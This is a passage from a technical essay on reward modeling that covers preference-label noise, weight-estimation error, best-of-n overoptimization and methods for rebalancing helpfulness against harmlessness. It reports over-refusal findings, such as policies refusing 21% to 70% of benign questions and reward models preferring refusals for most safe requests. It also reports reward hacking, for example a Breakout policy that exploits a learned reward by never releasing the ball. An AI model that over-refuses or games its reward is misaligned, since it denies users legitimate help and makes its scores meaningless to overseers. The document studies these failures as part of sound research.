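Repeated judgements are better evidence of preference noise. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants judged the same pairs again after three days. Choices they had marked "slightly better" were so inconsistent that the researchers tested reward models only on the "much better" ones. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) also reports more annotation errors among slight preferences.

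In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) showed 50 people a response they had just rejected, told them they had chosen it and asked them to explain why. They didn't notice the switch in 91% of 200 trials. They could no longer see both responses, so this may show poor memory rather than random choice. But their choices matched the dataset's existing labels only 56.1% of the time.

### How far off are the estimated weights?

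Even without flips, a few comparisons leave the weights uncertain. Suppose the features are exact, the user's true weights are w*, and the choices follow the Bradley–Terry model. Write Δᵢ for the difference in features between the two responses in pair i, pᵢ = σ(w*·Δᵢ) for the chance that the user picks the first, and zᵢ for the choice, which is 1 for the first response and 0 for the second. Logistic regression finds the weights ŵ for which

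Σ (zᵢ − σ(ŵ·Δᵢ))Δᵢ = 0.

Close to w*, the logistic function is nearly a straight line with slope pᵢ(1 − pᵢ). Replacing it with that line gives

ŵ − w* ≈ J⁻¹ Σ (zᵢ − pᵢ)Δᵢ, where J = Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ΔᵢΔᵢᵀ.

Each zᵢ − pᵢ has mean zero and variance pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), so the sum on the right has covariance J. The error in the weights therefore has covariance J⁻¹JJ⁻¹ = J⁻¹. J is the Fisher information, which measures how much information the comparisons provide about the weights.

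If the choices are all fairly close, pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) is about 1/4. With n comparisons, the covariance is then about (4/n)M⁻¹, where M is the average of ΔᵢΔᵢᵀ. For a new pair that differs by Δ, the error in the score difference has variance (4/n)ΔᵀM⁻¹Δ. Averaged over new pairs like the old ones, this comes to 4d/n for d features, so the typical error is

2√(d/n).

With 2 features and 30 comparisons, the typical error is about 0.52, which is larger than A's 0.2 lead over B in the wasps' nest example. An error reverses a ranking only if it exceeds the gap between the responses, as *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) points out, so an estimate this rough can still rank clearly different responses correctly. Reducing the typical error to 0.1 would take 800 comparisons with 2 features and 12,800 with 32. The formula fails when there are fewer comparisons than features, because J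 then has no inverse.

The directions in which the pairs differ can matter more than the number of pairs. Suppose helpfulness and harmlessness usually rise together, so that pairs typically differ by 1 along the direction (1, 1) but only by 0.1 along (1, −1). After 400 comparisons, the typical error in the weights is 0.1 along the first direction and 1 along the second. A and B differ by (0.4, −0.6), which lies mostly along the second direction, so the error in their score difference is about 0.7. If the pairs had varied by 1 in both directions, the error would have been 0.07.

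### What do flipped labels do?

Suppose a rater flips each choice with probability e. If one response leads by m, the rater picks it with probability

e + (1 − 2e)σ(m).

For a small lead, σ(m) is about 1/2 + m/4, so this probability is about 1/2 + (1 − 2e)m/4. A rater who never made mistakes would choose each response about as often if the lead were (1 − 2e)m. A flip rate of 20% therefore multiplies a small preference signal by 0.6. The random error in the weights stays about the same size, so measuring the weaker signal with the same relative precision takes 1/0.6², or about 2.8, times as many comparisons.

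This calculation assumes that flips are independent and equally common on every pair, and that leads are small. Large leads shrink more: with 20% flips, a true lead of 3 looks like a lead of about 1.2. More data cannot correct this, because the estimate settles on the shrunken value. If the flip rate is known, the developer can correct for it by putting the formula above into the loss.

A single flip rate below 50% preserves the majority choice for each pair, but flip rates that differ between features can change the ranking. Suppose a developer trains separate heads for helpfulness and harmlessness, and raters flip 5% of the helpfulness labels and 25% of the harmlessness labels. Small margins shrink to 0.9 and 0.5 times their noise-free size, respectively. Equal weights on the two heads then act roughly like weights of 0.64 on helpfulness and 0.36 on harmlessness, since 0.9/(0.9 + 0.5) is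 about 0.64.

This is enough to reverse the wasps' nest ranking, which changes at (0.6, 0.4). With equal weights, the careful response B wins by 0.1, but with the distorted weights, A wins by about 0.04. These figures assume that both heads would have had the same scale without flips, that each had enough data to make random error negligible, and that the developer doesn't rescale the scores. Large margins make the distortion worse, so if both true margins are 3, the effective balance is about 70 to 30.

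Wu trained reward models on HH-RLHF with some labels deliberately flipped. The average margin halved at a flip rate of 16% for a model with 86 million parameters and 33% for one with 2 billion. The small-margin formula predicts 25%. Flipping 10% of the labels lowered the smaller model's accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points, and its accuracy stayed above 61% up to a flip rate of 30%. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) likewise found that replacing half the training labels with arbitrary ones lowered RewardBench accuracy only from 84.3% to 75.7%. A developer who checks only accuracy could therefore miss a change of scale that matters when combining heads.

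The effect of noise also depends on which labels are flipped. When Wu reversed the 30% of pairs with the smallest margins, the signal nearly disappeared, but reversing the 30% with the largest margins left it mostly intact. When refitting a linear head, flipping the large-margin pairs should do more damage, because a wrong label on a pair with a large difference shifts the weights more. Wu trained whole networks, so the result may not apply to adaptation with frozen features. The experiment also reversed every label in the chosen group, which is harsher noise than raters' uncertainty about close pairs would produce.

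### Why more comparisons cannot replace more raters

Noise in one person's choices averages out over many comparisons from that person. Differences between the training raters and everyone else don't. Barreto and colleagues prove a bound that separates the two. Let m be the number of raters and n the number of comparisons from each. With probability at least 1 − δ, the gap between a model's average loss on the training data and on the whole population is at most

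(1/3m)·[g + √(g² + 18gm(V_within/n + V_between))], where g = ln(2/δ).

The loss is scaled to lie between 0 and 1. V_within is the average variance of the loss among one rater's comparisons, and V_between is the variance of the average loss across raters. Increasing n reduces only the first term, while increasing m reduces the whole bound, roughly in proportion to 1/√m.

For illustration, suppose V_within is 0.04, V_between is 0.01 and δ is 5%.

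| Raters | Comparisons per rater | Bound |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 100 | 0.062 |
| 60 | unlimited | 0.061 |
| 600 | 10 | 0.015 |
| 6,000 | 1 | 0.008 |

Collecting unlimited comparisons from the same 60 people barely lowers the bound, while spreading the original 6,000 comparisons over 600 people cuts it by three quarters. For a fixed number of comparisons, the bound is lowest when each rater makes only one.

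Collecting only one comparison from each rater would be a poor way to train a reward-feature model, however, because one comparison cannot reveal a rater's weights on 32 features. The formula applies to a model chosen before anyone sees the data. For a trained model, Barreto and colleagues double the bound and add terms that depend on how many models training could have produced. The result supports recruiting more raters, but each rater still has to make enough comparisons for the network to distinguish their preferences from other raters'.

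### How selection magnifies errors

Best-of-n selection favours responses that are good and also responses that the reward model overrates. The winner's score is therefore too high on average, even if the errors average zero over all the responses. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a formula for systems that keep the best-measured of several candidates. It also applies to best-of-n selection if the true rewards and the errors are independent and normally distributed:

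overstatement = (1 − h²)·s·κₙ.

Here s is the standard deviation of the scores, h² is the share of their variance that comes from true rewards, and κₙ is the expected maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution (1.77 for n = 16). The table shows the effect when true rewards have a standard deviation of 1.

| Standard deviation of score errors | Gain according to the scores | True gain |
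|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.77 | 1.77 |
| 0.5 | 1.97 | 1.58 |
| 1 | 2.50 | 1.25 |

As a reward model gets noisier, the improvement in its scores grows while the actual improvement in responses shrinks. Wu found the same pattern when using damaged reward models to select from up to 64 responses. Every model's scores rose with the number of candidates, but with half the training labels flipped, the selected responses were no better than random ones according to the model trained on the original labels. Policy optimisation can magnify errors further because it makes overrated responses more common, while selection only picks from existing responses.

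New weights can also amplify errors that had little effect under the old weights. Suppose the errors of the helpfulness and harmlessness heads are independent, with standard deviations of 0.1 and 0.3. The combined score's error has a standard deviation of 0.10 at weights of (0.8, 0.2) and 0.24 at (0.2, 0.8), an increase that a test under the old weights would not reveal.

New weights may also favour responses unlike those in the training comparisons. A developer who greatly increases the weight on harmlessness might get refusals and long warnings, which the raters seldom compared. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a deliberately simple example in which a model is accurate on average and well calibrated, but none of the benefit it predicts for the best option is real, because the optimiser picked that option from a region with little data. Good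 accuracy on ordinary responses therefore does not guarantee good selection under new weights.

### Which remedies help?

One common defence is to discard suspicious labels. Pan and colleagues leave out labels that contradict those of similar responses, and report better reward models. But this could harm reusable features. If 30% of raters consistently want the opposite of the rest, their choices may look like 30% of labels being flipped by noise. Removing them would give the network less training signal to represent the difference between the groups. The developer should check whether the contradictory labels come from the same people before discarding them.

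B-REX, an early method, handles uncertainty about the weights by keeping many plausible weight vectors. Brown and Niekum (2019), in *Deep Bayesian Reward Learning from Preferences*, froze a reward network for Atari games and drew 100,000 samples of its last-layer weights, with each weight vector appearing in proportion to how well it explained the preferences. Sampling took about five minutes on a laptop. A policy's successor features, one total for each of the 65 reward features, then gave its value under every sample.

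The benefit showed in Breakout, where one policy exploited the learned reward by never releasing the ball.

| Policy in Breakout | Average predicted return | 5th percentile of predictions | True average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barely trained | 0.8 | −1.7 | 2.2 |
| Trained for longer | 21.5 | 11.6 | 43.8 |
| Never releases the ball | 6,256.2 | −134.9 | 0.0 |

The useless policy ranked first by average prediction but last by 5th percentile. In some other games, the samples were less helpful for ranking policies. Brown and Niekum suspect that the features had overfitted the training preferences. B-REX treats the frozen features as exact, so its samples don't reflect uncertainty about distinctions the features miss. The preference labels came from the true game scores, so the experiment tested the effect of scarce data, not mistaken labels.

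*Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2026) represents each user as a normal distribution over possible preferences. An encoder produces one distribution per comparison and combines them, giving more weight to those with less uncertainty. The method then borrows information from other users by setting the user's weights based on how close the combined distribution is to those of several shared preference types.

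Its loss also moves the predicted probability closer to 50% when the types disagree. Suppose a user has weights of (0.5, 0.5) on two types, whose score differences for a pair are 3 and −1. The weighted average is 1, which ordinarily gives a 73% chance of choosing the first response. The differences have a variance of 4, which lowers this chance to about 65%.

The table gives accuracy for new users. "Shared model" means one ordinary reward model for everybody.

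| Data | Shared model | LoRe | Variational method |
|---|---|---|---|
| PersonalLLM, most varied users | 90.5% | 88.6% | 95.1% |
| TLDR, 150 comparisons per training rater | 60.4% | 61.0% | 62.4% |
| PRISM | 60.2% | 59.7% | 61.6% |

The gain is large for simulated users and small for real people. On PRISM it is 1.4 points, with spreads of 0.9 and 0.5 points between runs. LoRe did slightly worse than the shared model there, though it originally led by ten points. However, Lee and colleagues used a much smaller language model. They didn't test their method with the same weights for every user, so it is unclear how much the personal weights contribute.

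The predicted probabilities improved more clearly. On PRISM, the average gap between predicted and observed frequencies fell by 68%, and the Bradley–Terry loss fell from 0.686 to 0.635. Always predicting 50% would give a loss of 0.693, so the shared model's probabilities had been almost uninformative. But on TLDR, which has more data per rater, the gap grew slightly. Another weakness is that the user's distribution narrows with each comparison even if the answers contradict one another, because the formula for its width doesn't depend on how far apart the individual estimates are.

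SMORM, Zhang and colleagues' joint training method, trains the same features on both comparisons and attribute ratings, which may have different errors. With a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model and 40,000 comparisons, joint training raised the attribute head's RewardBench score from 66.0 to 79.9. With a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, it raised the single-score head's score from 64.2 to 71.0, while label smoothing, a standard defence against wrong labels, lowered it to 61.1.

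SMORM also limited the damage from optimisation. When Zhang and colleagues trained policies with PPO on prompts like those in the reward model's training data, an ordinary reward model's scores kept rising while a stronger model's ratings of the responses eventually fell. With SMORM, both kept rising. But they didn't vary the label noise, so the gains may come from the extra information in the ratings. Their theory also assumes that attribute ratings and overall preferences are positively related, and it concerns the plain average of the attributes, so it gives no guarantee for a user who puts most of the weight on an attribute that conflicts with the others.

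The error formula suggests asking the user about the pairs that add the most to J. *Reviving The Classics* (2025) does this with D-optimal design, which chooses the comparisons that maximize the determinant of J. Like PReF's rule for choosing questions, this favours directions that the user hasn't yet been asked about, and it also avoids pairs whose outcome is obvious. Reducing the number of questions by as much as PReF did with simulated users would roughly offset a 20% flip rate.

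Real users may save less, because the pairs that seem most informative are often the hardest to judge. At a flip rate of 30%, a close comparison carries only (1 − 0.6)², or 16%, of the information the formula assigns it. Its value under the formula would have to be about six times that of an easier, error-free comparison for the two to be equally informative. A program that selects questions should therefore use a higher flip rate for close pairs, which the developer can estimate by asking some users the same questions again.

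## Can the balance between helpfulness and harmlessness be reset this way?

A developer who wants to change the weights on helpfulness and harmlessness from (0.8, 0.2) to (0.4, 0.6) has to decide how much helpfulness to give up for a given gain in harmlessness. Existing preference data may help with this decision, depending on what the raters compared.

### What the raters judged

Much of the research on these two objectives uses HH-RLHF, a dataset from Anthropic. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) collected it in two separate parts, as they describe in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. For helpfulness, crowdworkers asked a language model for help with any text-based task and picked the more helpful and honest of two responses at each turn. For harmlessness, they tried to provoke harmful responses and picked the more harmful one. *Constitutional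 AI* (2022), a later Anthropic paper, confirms that the two parts were separate.

Each pair of responses therefore has a label for only one objective. For example, workers compared answers about editing a letter only on usefulness and answers about robbing a bank only on safety.

Bai and colleagues also collected more helpfulness comparisons (about 118,000) than harmlessness comparisons (about 44,000). Unlike in the helpfulness task, workers in the harmlessness task continued the conversation from the worse response, so the data contain few examples of good replies to harmful requests after the first turn. Some early policies recommended therapy at any sign of displeasure. Bai and colleagues think training had over-optimised harmlessness, which a simple refusal can satisfy, and under-optimised helpfulness. They partly fixed this by training the policy on a larger share of helpfulness prompts,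 so the mix of prompts also affects the balance.

In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) had raters judge each pair of responses separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. Raters also marked each response as safe or unsafe, using 14 categories of harm. For a question about how to become a serial killer, they would rank a full answer higher for helpfulness and a refusal higher for harmlessness. Conflicting pairs like this one help a network learn separate features.

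Even these labels don't determine the relative weights of the two objectives. In the wasps' nest example, a rater would mark response A as more helpful and response B as more harmless. Both labels are compatible with every pair of positive weights, because each concerns only one feature. If the rater also said that B was better overall, and always chose the response with the higher reward, we would learn that 0.4w₁ is less than 0.6w₂, so the weight on helpfulness is less than 1.5 times the weight on harmlessness. More overall choices, on pairs with different trade-offs, would narrow the range of possible weights. The scales of two separately trained heads can't replace such choices, because the scales also depend on how consistent the raters were.

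People seem to find it harder to judge which response is better overall than to judge helpfulness and safety separately. When Dai and colleagues collected overall judgments for comparison, raters agreed 61.7% of the time, compared with 69.0% for helpfulness and 66.5% for safety. In quality checks, the researchers approved less than 80% of the overall labels, compared with at least 90% of the separate ones. Some of the disagreement may reflect differences in how people value the two objectives, but these figures don't show how much comes from that and how much from confusion.

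### Seven fixed weights and one adjusted weight

Dai and colleagues set a limit on harm, so they did not have to choose how much harm to accept for a given gain in helpfulness. They trained a reward model R for helpfulness and a separate cost model C for harmfulness. Training on safe and unsafe labels pushed the cost above zero for unsafe responses and below zero for safe ones, so zero marked the boundary between them. They then trained the language model to maximise average reward while keeping average cost below a chosen limit.

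In practice, training maximises R − λC while adjusting λ, the weight on harmlessness, to meet the developer's limit on average harm. The weight rises when average harm is above the limit and falls when it is below.

Comparison runs trained the model on R − νC with the weight ν fixed at 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 or 100. GPT-4 compared the responses with those of the starting model, Alpaca-7B. Weights of 0.5 or less and weights of 5 or more over-optimised one objective at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 gave a better balance, but adjusting the weight during training improved the responses more.

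The reward and cost models could stay the same for every value of ν, but the language model had to be optimised separately for each value. The experiment therefore shows that changing the weight on a fixed score changes how the language model behaves, but not that a developer can avoid retraining it.

It also doesn't show that fixed weights are worse in principle. If training with a KL penalty always found the exact optimum, and the adjusted weight settled at 1.4, a run with ν fixed at 1.4 from the start would produce the same policy. The advantage Dai and colleagues found for the adjusted weight could come from the gaps between the seven fixed values they tested, or from a changing weight helping an imperfect optimiser.

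These results are from 2023 and used a model based on the first LLaMA. Later results for the adjusted weight are less favourable. *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors* (Liang, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) applied Safe RLHF to newer models. The Llama 3.1 8B version refused to answer 21% of benign factual questions. In a small study where people ranked responses from four methods, Safe RLHF won 55% of its pairwise comparisons on harmlessness but only 32% on helpfulness. Liang and colleagues suspect that it had over-optimised harmlessness, which the adjusted weight was supposed to prevent. They did not repeat the test of seven fixed weights.

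### Do the objectives interfere inside one reward model?

Safe RLHF uses a separate network for each objective, so training on one can't damage the features learned for the other. A shared network takes less compute to train and run, but it's only suitable for reweighting if it keeps both objectives intact. *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (Tanwar and Atanasova, 2026) tests 54 small reward models for interference between the objectives. It trains each of six SmolLM2 and GPT-2 models in three ways, on HH-RLHF's helpfulness data, on its harmlessness data and on both, with three random seeds for each.

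The table shows accuracy in per cent. The first two rows are averages over the individual tests. XSTest contains unsafe requests that a model should refuse and safe requests that sound dangerous.

| Test | Trained on helpfulness | Trained on harmlessness | Trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 helpfulness tests | 51 | 44 | 50 |
| 8 harmlessness tests | 31 | 71 | 61 |
| XSTest, should refuse | 12 | 99 | 86 |
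| XSTest, should answer | 91 | 6 | 64 |

Tanwar and Atanasova conclude that training on both objectives causes interference. On average, the mixed models scored about ten points lower on harmlessness and one point lower on helpfulness than the specialised models. However, the models trained only on harmlessness preferred refusals for almost every request, including 94% of the safe requests in XSTest. Only the mixed models got most of both the safe and unsafe requests right. Bai and colleagues similarly found that preference models trained mainly for one quality did much worse than chance on the other, while models trained on both learned when to help and when to refuse.

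To see how the models represent the two objectives, Tanwar and Atanasova averaged each neuron's activation over the relevant training data and selected the top 10%. They compared the neurons selected in the helpfulness models with those selected in the harmlessness models. About 50% of the neurons in either set were in both, compared with 30% for random sets with the same number of neurons in each layer.

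They tested how much these neurons matter by ablating them, which means setting their activations to zero. In the mixed models, ablating the shared neurons lowered accuracy by 10.0 points on harmlessness tests and 4.4 points on helpfulness tests. Ablating the neurons that belonged to only one objective lowered accuracy by at most 1.2 points.

This is good evidence that the shared neurons matter, but weaker evidence that they represent anything specific to helpfulness or harmlessness. All the reward models built on a given base model started with the same parameters, and some neurons may be highly active on almost any text. These neurons would appear in both sets, and removing them would hurt performance on almost any task. The random comparison accounts for differences between layers but not for such neurons.

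In the specialised models, removing the neurons for one objective seemed to improve the other, but this may just be because ablation weakens the model's preferences, which raises accuracy wherever the model was worse than chance. Without its selected neurons, the average harmlessness model was correct on 33% of safe XSTest requests, up from 6%, but its accuracy on unsafe requests fell from 99% to 71%. Both figures moved towards the 50% expected from guessing, as did the results of most of the other tests. The reward scores also moved closer to zero.

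Tanwar and Atanasova also tested for conflict more directly. They copied the shared neurons' activations from each specialised model into the mixed model and recorded whether the two copies changed accuracy in the same direction, scoring agreement as +1 and disagreement as −1. On harmlessness tests, the average was −0.5, compared with +0.375 for random neurons. If every copy had some effect, −0.5 would mean that the two copies changed accuracy in opposite directions three times out of four. On helpfulness tests, the average was −0.04, so there was hardly any sign of conflict.

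The shared neurons thus seem to encode different things in the two specialised models, at least on harmlessness tests. But one network could still represent both objectives. For example, if one neuron stores the sum of helpfulness and harmlessness and another stores their difference, removing either neuron damages both objectives, but a linear head can still combine the objectives with any weights.

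The evidence therefore doesn't show that developers need separate models or separate sets of neurons for each objective. It does give a reason to be careful about training a shared network on one combined score, which is how the mixed models learned. To find out whether those models lost information, researchers could freeze a mixed model, fit one linear head for helpfulness and another for harmlessness, and compare them with the specialised models. If the new heads performed as well, the problem would be in the mixed model's original head, and the model's features could be kept.

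Model size may matter too. Bai and colleagues trained preference models with 13 million to 52 billion parameters and found that larger ones did better on both objectives at once and were much less sensitive to the proportions of helpfulness and harmlessness data. The interference may therefore be worse in small GPT-2 models than in the models that developers use now.

### Preparing a policy for later selection

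Even when a reward model scores responses correctly under new weights, the language model may rarely write the ones it favours. Takakura, Wachi and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Aware Meta-Alignment of LLMs via Non-Linear GRPO*, address this by training the language model for best-of-n selection. Their objective is

w₁·R_helpful + (1 − w₁)·R_harmless − β·KL.

R_helpful is the expected helpfulness of the response that best-of-n picks for helpfulness, and R_harmless is the expected harmlessness of the response it picks for harmlessness. Training therefore rewards a policy whose samples include a helpful response and a harmless response, even if no single response is both.

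An example where responses are numbers y between 0 and 1 illustrates the difference. One reward is 1 − y², which favours 0, and the other is 1 − (1 − y)², which favours 1. Training on the average of the two produces a policy that always outputs 0.5, which scores 0.75 on each. If the system will choose between two samples, the best policy instead spreads its responses evenly from 0 to 1. A single sample averages 0.67 on each reward, but the better of two averages 0.83 on whichever reward the user wants.

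However, preparing a policy for both extremes can make compromises harder to find. For a user who wants an equal balance, picking the better of two samples from the varied policy by the average of the two rewards earns about 0.71, while the policy that always writes 0.5 earns 0.75.

In the main experiment, Takakura and colleagues trained Alpaca 7B on HH-RLHF prompts with two 4-billion-parameter reward models, one for each objective, and used larger reward models to judge the results. They sampled eight responses per prompt during training. Each response's training signal depended on how much the best of four responses would improve if the model wrote that response more often, so differences between poor responses counted for little. They repeated this for several values of w₁.

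Without best-of-n selection, the method did no better than ordinary training on the weighted rewards. When the system picked the best of four, it achieved better combinations of helpfulness and harmlessness. The results were similar for the best of eight and for a Mistral 7B model.

However, w₁ is part of the training objective, so each new value requires another training run. After training, the user can change only the reward used for selection. The two scores in the objective also come from separate selections, one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness, so a good pair of scores doesn't mean that the same response does well on both.

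### Changing the balance by adding parameters

Liang and colleagues' own method, Preference Vector, changes the policy's parameters directly. It starts from one language model and trains four copies with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from comparisons without a separate reward model. Two copies learn from the helpfulness labels, one with the original labels and one with every label reversed. The other two do the same with the harmlessness labels. Subtracting the parameters of the reversed copy from those of the original one gives a vector for each objective:

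v_helpful = θ_helpful − θ_unhelpful and v_harmless = θ_harmless − θ_harmful.

The developer then adds the vectors to the starting model's parameters θ₀:

θ = θ₀ + η₁v_helpful + η₂v_harmless.

Changing η₁ or η₂ takes seconds and needs no further training. Liang and colleagues tested all 25 combinations on Llama 3.1 8B, with each coefficient set to −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1. Helpfulness and harmlessness, as scored by Safe RLHF's reward and cost models, changed smoothly in the intended directions.

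With both coefficients at 1, the model scored higher on helpfulness than the Safe RLHF version (2.0 vs. 1.6) but lower on harmlessness (3.3 vs. 5.4). It refused 10% of benign factual questions, about half as many as Safe RLHF. In the human study, it won 78% of comparisons on helpfulness and 52% on harmlessness. Training the four copies took 4 hours on eight H100 processors, compared with 19 for Safe RLHF.

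Each vector can affect qualities other than its own, so the coefficients don't set a fixed trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness. On a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, adding a third vector for supportive counselling lowered the helpfulness score from 1.39 to 1.04 and the harmlessness score from 3.59 to 2.91. A developer who adds a preference may therefore have to adjust the earlier coefficients to restore the balance. Liang and colleagues chose a default coefficient of 1 by trying different values on validation data, and they leave a more principled way of choosing coefficients to future work.

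The method also depends on how the copies were trained. Replacing DPO with PPO raised the 8-billion-parameter model's scores to 2.5 for helpfulness and 5.9 for harmlessness, but the model refused 70% of the benign factual questions. A developer who looked only at the two scores would have preferred this version. Helpfulness vectors from different random seeds had an average cosine similarity of 0.999 with DPO but only 0.26 with PPO, so the PPO vectors didn't capture a stable direction.

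The table compares the three approaches.

| Approach | What it reuses | What it trains beforehand | How the balance changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF with fixed weights | A reward model and a cost model | Both models | One training run per weight, with extreme weights favouring one objective |
| Inference-aware meta-alignment | Two reward models and a varied policy | The reward models and the policy | A switch between rewards at selection, or one training run per value of w₁ |
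| Preference Vector | Differences between policies' parameters | Four policies | Smoothly over 25 tested combinations, without further training |

Preference Vector comes closest to what a developer wants in practice, but it doesn't use reward features to change the balance. Neither does multi-objective decoding, which mixes policies' next-token predictions. Both methods succeed by combining separately trained policies, so their success isn't evidence about whether one reward model's features would still work after the same change of weights.

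### Has anyone changed only the two weights?

No published experiment seems to have frozen one reward model's shared features, changed only the weights on helpfulness and harmlessness, and checked the new scores against people's choices for each balance. Safe RLHF kept its scores fixed while changing their weights, but the scores came from two separate networks, and the experiment measured only the retrained policies. The SARM experiment multiplied the weight of a safety feature but didn't check whether the new ranking matched anyone's preferences.

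*Pragma-VL* (2026) includes a related test on models that process images and text. After training one of its reward models with separate heads for helpfulness and harmlessness, the researchers froze both heads and trained only a small network to combine their outputs. Policies trained with this reward model improved only marginally, while an alternative with parallel heads did much better. A reward model with a single head led to policies that refused harmful and legitimate requests alike. This supports keeping the objectives apart, but the small network learned one fixed way of combining them. The weak result could also come from that network rather than the frozen parts.

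Other researchers have changed only the head, but for different reasons. *HARVE* (2026) edits a linear head to make it less sensitive to directions associated with reward hacking. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) freezes the language-model part of a reward model and updates only the head, because retraining the whole reward model alongside the policy would take too much computation. Both treat the frozen features as good enough to keep, but neither tests a new balance between helpfulness and harmlessness.

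The missing experiment would not be especially expensive. Researchers could train one network with two heads on data like Safe RLHF's, then freeze it. They could ask raters for overall choices in two applications, such as the homework tutor and the toxicologists' reference tool, and fit the two weights separately for each. They could then compare each result with a reward model trained from scratch for that application. About 800 close comparisons per application should be enough to estimate two weights fairly precisely, though a real study might need more because Dai and colleagues' raters often disagreed about overall choices.
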